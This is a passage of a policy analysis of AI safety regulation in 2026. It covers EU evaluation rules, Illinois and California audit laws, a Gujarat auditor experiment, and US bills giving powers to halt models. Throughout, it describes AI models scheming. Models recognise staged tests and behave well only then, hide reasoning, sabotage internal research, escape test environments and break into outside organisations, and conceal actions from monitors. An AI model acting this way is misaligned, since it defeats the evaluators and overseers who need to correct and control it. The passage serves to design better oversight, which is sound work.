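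Changing the tests and keeping them secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them. The Code requires open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. It also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the material from outside evaluators' test runs without permission, so a company should not be able to turn an evaluator's questions into training data. Secrecy helps less when a model recognises the general style of a test rather than a particular question. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the tests, although evaluators could share their methods confidentially with the AI Office.

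Deeper access would help evaluators check whether a model that behaves well is also reasoning honestly. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Evaluators embedded in a company could see what the company changed after each failed test, though a model that hides its reasoning might still fool them.

Evaluators can also combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose each of three checks misses half of all scheming models, and the initial estimate is again 10 per cent. If the checks fail independently, passing all three lowers the estimate to about 1.4 per cent. If the same scheming models pass all three, it falls only to about 5.3 per cent, as it would after a single check. Three staged tests probably fail together, because a model that recognises one may recognise them all. A staged test, an examination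 of the model's activations and a search of its records from real work would probably fail together less often. The Code requires some of this variety. Companies must keep monitoring a model after release and give outside evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought where available.

Searching the records of real work is probably the most useful of these checks, but the Code lets each company choose how it monitors a model after release.

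### Models that never go on sale

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. So if a model eventually goes on sale, its developer must assess it beforehand and tell the AI Office how it has used the model, including to build or supervise other models.

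It is much less clear what applies to a model that the developer never sells, such as the research model behind most of the July break-in. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers dispute this because they think the research exemption covers testing.

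Even if the official is right, the duties would start only after the model had escaped. The prospect of a fine might still make a company contain its models better, but it would do little about a model that quietly sabotages research inside the company, because nothing would reach the EU market until much later. A company that kept its best models for internal use, as some OpenAI and Anthropic employees have discussed, might also avoid most of the Act's duties for those models.

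The exemption is useful because researchers who study scheming sometimes need to build deceptive models, and a rule that treated each one as a product would slow their work. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for small experiments and still require evaluations of any highly capable model that a company uses widely in its own work.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models,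 including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Virkkunen said the reason for the rules is that competition is so fierce that companies may release products they have not tested enough, which is much the same problem the economic models describe. She added that AI models are becoming harder to evaluate, that evaluating them takes expertise and enough time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on outside evaluation with its requests.

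In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic over agents that had broken into three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin, the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests in this investigation were separate from those sent in August.

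The Hugging Face break-in would test both the Code's reporting rules and the research exemption. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. Deception that harms nobody does not trigger these deadlines, although it could oblige a company to update its report on the model. The break-in took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

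The enforcement reported by early December consisted of requests for information, with no fines or orders to withdraw a model. According to Mondaq, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are inadequate. That would be the first time under the Act that a regulator rather than the developer chose the tests. It would also show whether the AI Office has the staff and methods to find something a developer missed.

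## Illinois's SB 315 and required audits

Under California's SB 53, a company judges for itself whether it has followed its published safety framework, unless a whistleblower or the attorney general steps in. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require an outside auditor to check this every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

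### What the law requires

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to large frontier developers, which the act defines using California's thresholds for computing power and revenue (more than $500 million a year). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent requirement.

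The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards for company accounts, but auditors of frontier models have far less guidance. The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on what the auditor finds.

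The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. The company may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

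A developer that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers may instead comply with a federal law that Illinois recognises as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits that are at least as strict in substance.

### Checking the company or testing the model

SB 315 requires the auditor to check whether the company has followed its framework and the other rules in the same section of the act. It does not require the auditor to test whether a model schemes.

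Suppose a company promises in its framework to run 500 staged tests for deception before each release and to have two people read every suspicious record. The auditor would check that the company did both, and should report it if it ran only 200 tests. But a model that schemes could recognise all 500 as tests and behave well, and the auditor could still truthfully report full compliance because the company had kept its promise.

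*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024, *Journal of Physics: Complexity*) distinguishes governance audits, which check procedures, from technical audits, which look for ways a system can fail. SB 315 requires a governance audit. Governance audits are by far the more common kind in regulation, but they give no direct evidence of what a system does.

Two provisions of SB 315 could still bring an auditor closer to examining the model itself. The company's framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company, so the auditor has to check whatever the company promised to do about that risk. The section of the law covered by the audit also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claims that its tests found no dangerous deception, a thorough auditor would check the claim against the raw test records, but a less careful one might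 accept the company's summary.

The required audit may not cover incident reporting. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and uses California's definition of deception by a model. The reporting duty is in a different section of the act, outside the audit's stated scope, so the auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but perhaps not whether it reported them to the state. A court might interpret the scope more broadly, because the clause on equivalent federal laws refers to audits of incident reporting as if SB 315 already required them.

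A compliance audit helps against scheming because it can catch a developer that cuts its tests short, which is the easiest way to avoid finding scheming. In the worked example, the fine for skipping tests had to exceed 80 if inspectors caught one case in ten, but a fine of 9 is enough if auditors catch nine in ten. Illinois's actual penalties are still small. Even if auditors caught every violation, a developer would have to commit three before the maximum fines exceeded the $5.8 million that a three-week delay cost in the earlier calculation. A published report of a breach might cost the developer more than the fine, because customers who pay extra for a tested model would learn that the developer had not run the tests it advertised.

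However, an audit also gives a company more reason to keep its framework vague. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance but cannot require a better test.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed two California bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a company to hire one.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must disclose their methods and any certifications, but the act does not require them to pass an exam. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors after giving them a chance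 to respond.

The California act's rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois, which bans a "financial interest" without defining it. In California, auditors may not audit their own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A former employee of the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing anything they were responsible for there. Legislators weakened the rule on auditors going to work for companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

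Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and no one is required to publish it. But the report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, which SB 315 does not explicitly require. If a company refused to show the auditor records that mattered to the audit, the auditor would have to report the refusal.

SB 813 comes closer to testing models. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

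An audit under SB 813 gives a company little protection in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can present the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the court decides how much weight to give it. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered far more protection, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

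That presumption would have handled scheming poorly. A model could have earned its certificate by behaving well only during tests, and the claimant would have had to rebut the presumption with evidence held mostly by the company. But the presumption would also have given developers a strong reason to hire these auditors. Under the final law, demand for the audits will depend on customers, insurers, and companies that hope an audit will impress a jury.

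### What an honest auditor stands to lose

An Illinois developer is not allowed to pay an auditor extra for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If reporting a serious breach raises its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, reporting it costs the auditor $2 million on average. Suppose also that the auditor would lose $15 million in business if people found out that it had ignored the breach. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, ignoring the breach costs $750,000 on average, so an auditor that cares only about profit would ignore it. If the chance is 20 per cent, ignoring the breach costs $3 million on average, so the same auditor would report it.

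Because there are few frontier developers, each one is a valuable client for an auditor. A shortage of auditors could partly offset this, since a developer that dismissed a strict auditor might struggle to find another. But the shortage could also weaken auditors' independence. Bova notes that technical audits are expensive and likely to require the kind of talent and experience found at the large AI companies. The people best able to audit a developer may therefore have worked for one or hope to work for one.

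Bova models what happens if a government pays for audits but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In the main version, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies copy peers who are doing well. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and loses 1 unit of money without government support, while a bad auditor catches none and breaks even. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have, and some are careful only if they have a good one.

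In the model, paying auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch fails. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and companies become as careless as they would have been without auditors.

Bova recommends paying every auditor the 1.2 in advance and taking it back from any that miss an unsafe company. A good auditor whose clients behave safely then makes 0.2, while a bad auditor whose clients behave unsafely makes nothing. In the model, many auditors then choose to be good and companies become safer. The effect is weaker when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. If the payment is too large, auditors may also slow companies down when the risk is low.

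The policy works only if the government finds out what auditors missed. Bova's calculation assumes that it always does. If it found out about only one miss in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. A whistleblower might reveal that a company had skipped a test, but a model's successful scheming might never be discovered, so the bad auditor would keep the money.

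### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to such changes comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of measuring the pollution properly, so some auditors had probably not measured it.

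The experiment covered 473 plants in the areas of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which helped to fund it, 233 of them came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings without warning. The chance of a repeat check was 20 per cent.
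- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeat checks showed them to be.

In 29 per cent of audits under the old system, the auditor falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). It fell most at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

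Because the experiment introduced the four changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's AB 1405 | The new system in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The researchers, at random |
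| Who pays | The company | The company | A central pool |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | The state, if somebody complains | An independent agency, at random |
| Who receives the full report | The company | The company | The plant and the regulator |

### What carries over to AI

The finding about honesty probably applies best to SB 315. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had to be certified, faced a limit on repeat business and could be removed, but they still filed false reports. SB 315 has no limit on repeat business, and its penalties apply to developers, not auditors.

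Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, the agency could return to the same place within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant, but nobody has an instrument that measures scheming. A second team could rerun some of a company's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose an auditor who had accepted false figures. But if the model recognised the tests, both teams would get the same wrong answer, and a bonus for accuracy would reward the auditor for that answer. The Gujarat reforms would therefore help most with questions that a second auditor can settle, such as whether the company ran the promised tests or switched off a monitor.

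A regulator could also test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could plant a few invented cases of deception among the records an auditor has to search. An auditor who missed them all would have searched badly or not at all. This would measure the auditor's skill even if nobody knew whether the real model schemes, but it would cover only the kinds of deception the regulator had thought of.

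Illinois could adopt central payment by adding audit fees to the charge that SB 315 already imposes on large developers for a share of the cost of administering the act. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company covered less than 1 per cent of its revenue. As in Bova's model, the state could also pay the auditor in advance and take the money back if somebody later discovered a breach that the auditor should have caught.

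Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors. If only three firms can do the work and one has a conflict of interest, the state can choose between only two. The state might also assign a worse auditor than a careful company would have chosen. It could limit this risk by drawing from a list of approved specialists, perhaps the organisations California designates under SB 813, and by letting a company object to an auditor for a stated reason.

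An auditor could check most of a company's promises from documents, but searching for scheming requires access to the model's chain of thought and the logs of the model's work inside the company, and a chance to run new tests. The access that Anthropic has voluntarily given embedded evaluators is much closer to this. SB 315's limits on copying and note-taking protect secrets, but they could make it impractical to search thousands of records. A company could instead let auditors run their own search software on its computers, without the records leaving the company.

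Under SB 315, even the attorney general has a right only to a redacted report. The act does not require companies to hand over unredacted audit reports, though legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some, because the act exempts any the state holds from public records requests. In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as the plant. If auditors in Illinois sent the full report directly to the attorney general, a company could not hide a serious finding by claiming it was a trade secret. But the company would also have more reason to avoid looking for such problems, unless the law required it to.

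None of these changes would make a yearly audit fast enough to stop a dangerous release. Within eleven weeks in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled its successor and released another model. An auditor in Illinois might report a skipped test months after the model went on sale. SB 315 would then let the state fine the company but not withdraw the model.

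## The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

Under SB 53 and SB 315, a state can seek a fine from a developer but cannot order it to stop using a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce give such an order, even for a model the developer has never released. Tests for scheming rarely produce conclusive evidence, so the usefulness of this power against scheming depends on how much evidence the Secretary would need before giving an order.

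Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other House members, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives the same date. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the bill to June, probably because Obernolte and Trahan published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They later split that draft into separate bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

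### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into groups by size. Each group has its own duties as well as all those of the groups of smaller developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
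| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; regularly report the risks of internal use to the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

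The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer is far below California's $500 million a year. A company that spent heavily on models but sold little would still have to hire an auditor, which matters if companies keep their best models for internal use. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

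The yearly audit would resemble the one in Illinois, where an outsider checks whether a company followed its own framework. But the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, making it harder for a company to protect itself with vague promises. The licensed evaluator would have a broader job than the auditor. At least every six months, it would have to judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one.

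The evaluator has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply to scheming because a developer that expects its model to speed up medical research could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any uncertain risk.

An evaluator must lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This resembles Bova's proposal to take money back from auditors who miss something, and neither penalty applies if nobody discovers the scheming.

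Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. They could not delay the deadline by investigating for a month, as they might under California's SB 53. The bill copies SB 53's clause on deception, but unlike that law it also counts any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it, takes the phrase to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's threshold.

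Breaking these rules could cost a developer $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. In the earlier calculation, a three-week delay for testing cost a developer $5.8 million, so breaking one rule for six days could cost more than the delay.

### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage. "Imminent" means "present or impending".

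The procedure has several stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary determination. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
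3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Before then, a court can hear only constitutional objections.

A model could therefore be out of use for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully.

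An order could block only some uses of a model. If evaluators suspected scheming, the Secretary could let researchers keep studying the model but forbid the company to use it to write code for its successor. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, because that output could pass a hidden aim on to them.

The 45-day limit on provisional orders is a bigger problem for scheming than for most dangers. Apollo's staff needed about six months of access to study two OpenAI models, so the evidence might still be inconclusive when the order ran out. The Secretary could not then issue a second provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

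### Anthropic's draft and two other bills

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft requires testing, public reports and outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

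These limits are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to stop a model, even if it found an imminent risk, and that no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* says that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. After this suspension and its dispute with the Pentagon in February, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since an official could use an emergency power to punish a company the administration disliked. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection, because the Secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days before any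 court examined the evidence. But a judge would probably take longer to act than the Secretary and would have less technical help.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, wants developers to be able to shut their systems down on demand. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". One kind of covered incident is a system concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. This is closer to the definition of scheming than the FRONTIER Act's clause on deception, because it does not require a link to a catastrophe.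 However, it excludes anything that happens in structured testing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

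### One suspected schemer under four proposals

Suppose a very large developer uses Kestrel, an imaginary unreleased model, to write software. Outside evaluators find that Kestrel hides mistakes in some staged tests. The records of its real work also have gaps, which could be deliberate or caused by a logging fault. Kestrel has hurt nobody, but the evaluators put the chance that it is scheming at 40 per cent.

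| Proposal | Who could stop Kestrel | What they would have to establish | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary determination is enough at first | As soon as the order reaches the company |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe | Depends on the court |
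| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | That Kestrel has concealed something from monitoring outside a test | As soon as practicable after an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody would need to decide | Nothing about Kestrel, if it counts as advanced AI | The pause would already apply |

The main difficulty in applying the FRONTIER Act is judging how likely scheming is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a scheming model in Kestrel's position would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster within a few months. Because Kestrel may not be scheming, its chance of causing one is lower, at 0.8 per cent. The bill gives no number for a "material" risk, so one Secretary might act on this estimate and another might not. The expected damage is at least $8 million, which is more than the $5.8 million cost of a three-week delay, so a three-week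 halt would be worthwhile if it was long enough to find and fix the fault.

The evaluators must refer Kestrel to the Secretary within 72 hours only if they decide it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department can order an additional assessment at any time, even if the evaluators are less certain. This may be the most useful power in the bill for a case like Kestrel's, because officials could get better evidence without first proving that a disaster was close.

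Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators who find an imminent risk, but the government would then have to persuade a judge to stop the model. A company's lawyers could point out that the evaluators thought Kestrel was probably not scheming. The judge might agree that the model was suspicious and still refuse.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the staged tests would not be grounds for an order, but the gaps in the records would be if Kestrel had made them to hide something. Homeland Security would have to decide that concealment had occurred, and a 40 per cent chance would not be enough, but it would not have to show that anybody was in danger. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It might also argue that the bill does not cover Kestrel, because the definition of a covered company depends on revenue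 from technology the company sells.

The Sanders–Casar bill would not require proof that a model is scheming before pausing it, but it would also pause honest models. The new agency would still need a way to tell the two apart before it could safely let development resume. Under the other three proposals, only the developer could stop Kestrel on suspicion alone.

### What an unused power would change

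The power to halt models could make developers more careful even if no Secretary ever used it. In the worked example, a developer gains 8 by skipping tests, and first place is worth 80 more than second. If a halt would drop the developer from first place to second, testing would be the better choice whenever skipping tests raised the chance of a halt by more than 10 percentage points. A developer might also delay a suspicious model voluntarily, because its own delay would probably be shorter and less embarrassing than one the government ordered.

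This effect depends on whether companies expect the government to act. CNA reports that President Trump has called those who want to slow AI down "negative forces". Developers might reasonably conclude that his Commerce Secretary would stop a model only after something had gone badly wrong.

The same power could discourage candor. In the earlier example, a thorough search of a developer's logs had a 5 per cent chance of finding an incident that would cost 40 to report. If one report in four also led to a halt that cost 80, the average cost of a report would rise to 60, and the expected cost of searching would rise from 2 to 3. Staff might stop writing down their suspicions. An evaluator that wanted to keep its client could call a risk "serious" instead of "imminent" and so avoid the duty to refer it.

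The FRONTIER Act limits this problem in part by giving evaluators the right to see a very large developer's records and question its staff, so that less depends on what the company volunteers. Narrow orders would also help, because a developer has less to fear from reporting a suspicion if the likely result is losing one internal use of the model for a month rather than a complete shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure would be considered when penalties are set, but this provision would not make a shutdown order less likely.

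Anthropic's draft would probably discourage candour less than the FRONTIER Act would, because a halt would be harder to obtain under it. For the same reason, it would give developers less incentive to test.

### Who should write the rules

AI companies argue that they understand their models better than legislators do, and that one national standard would be easier to follow than many state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

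Congress had rejected broader attempts at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models, but only for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the draft's critics, and two technology trade associations among its supporters. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make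 it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers only three subjects, but it has no end date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the preemption's targets. California probably could not adopt the independent testing that its experts recommended in November. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, which is important because the federal bill has none.

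Anthropic has opposed some federal limits on state AI laws and proposed others. In 2025 the company lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. In June 2026 it told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Its October draft would override state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. This is consistent with its June position if the draft is rigorous enough, but Anthropic wrote the standard by which the government could stop its own models.

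On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would meet the request for audits and part of the request for government standards, but not the request to keep state laws.

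The letter's concern about industry influence is reasonable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Legislators may have preferred modest bills because companies had already shown that the rules were workable. But industry practice is a poor model for rules about scheming, since companies do not yet have a reliable test for it. Their expertise is more useful for designing tests than for deciding how much risk other people should bear.

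### The case for waiting

The main argument against regulating now is that the harm is still hypothetical. Baker Botts points out that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Because the tests are unreliable, an official might stop a harmless model and delay any benefits. A rival in China could gain ground in the meantime, and rules written in 2026 might lock in testing methods that models soon learn to recognise. Companies have also only just begun to try embedded evaluators and the White House accord.

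These arguments are stronger against a broad power to halt models than against audits and incident reports, which would provide some of the missing evidence. The FRONTIER Act also exempts small companies from most of its duties. Waiting for a clear case is especially risky with scheming, because a model that hides its aims well might give no clear sign of them until it has caused serious harm.

### After the November elections

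Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, up to 31 more votes than Democrats will have in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

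In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, but by the end of the month Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

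Trahan's changes would bring the bill closer to what the coalition asked for, but might make it harder to enact. Trump urged Congress in June to override state AI rules, but the revised bill would leave the strictest ones in force. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has also drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so a compromise could start from that bill instead.

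A new House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members from both parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards with independent checks, fines and protection for whistleblowers. States may still act before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and no federal law yet prevents those states from passing laws like those in California or Illinois.

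## Liability bills after the 2026 incidents

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require an official to decide that a model was dangerous before it caused harm. Liability makes somebody pay after the harm, and the expectation of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. By October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), though experts doubted that American law covered agents that act against their developers' wishes. Members of both parties had begun to draft bills to fill the gap.

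### Two bills about agents

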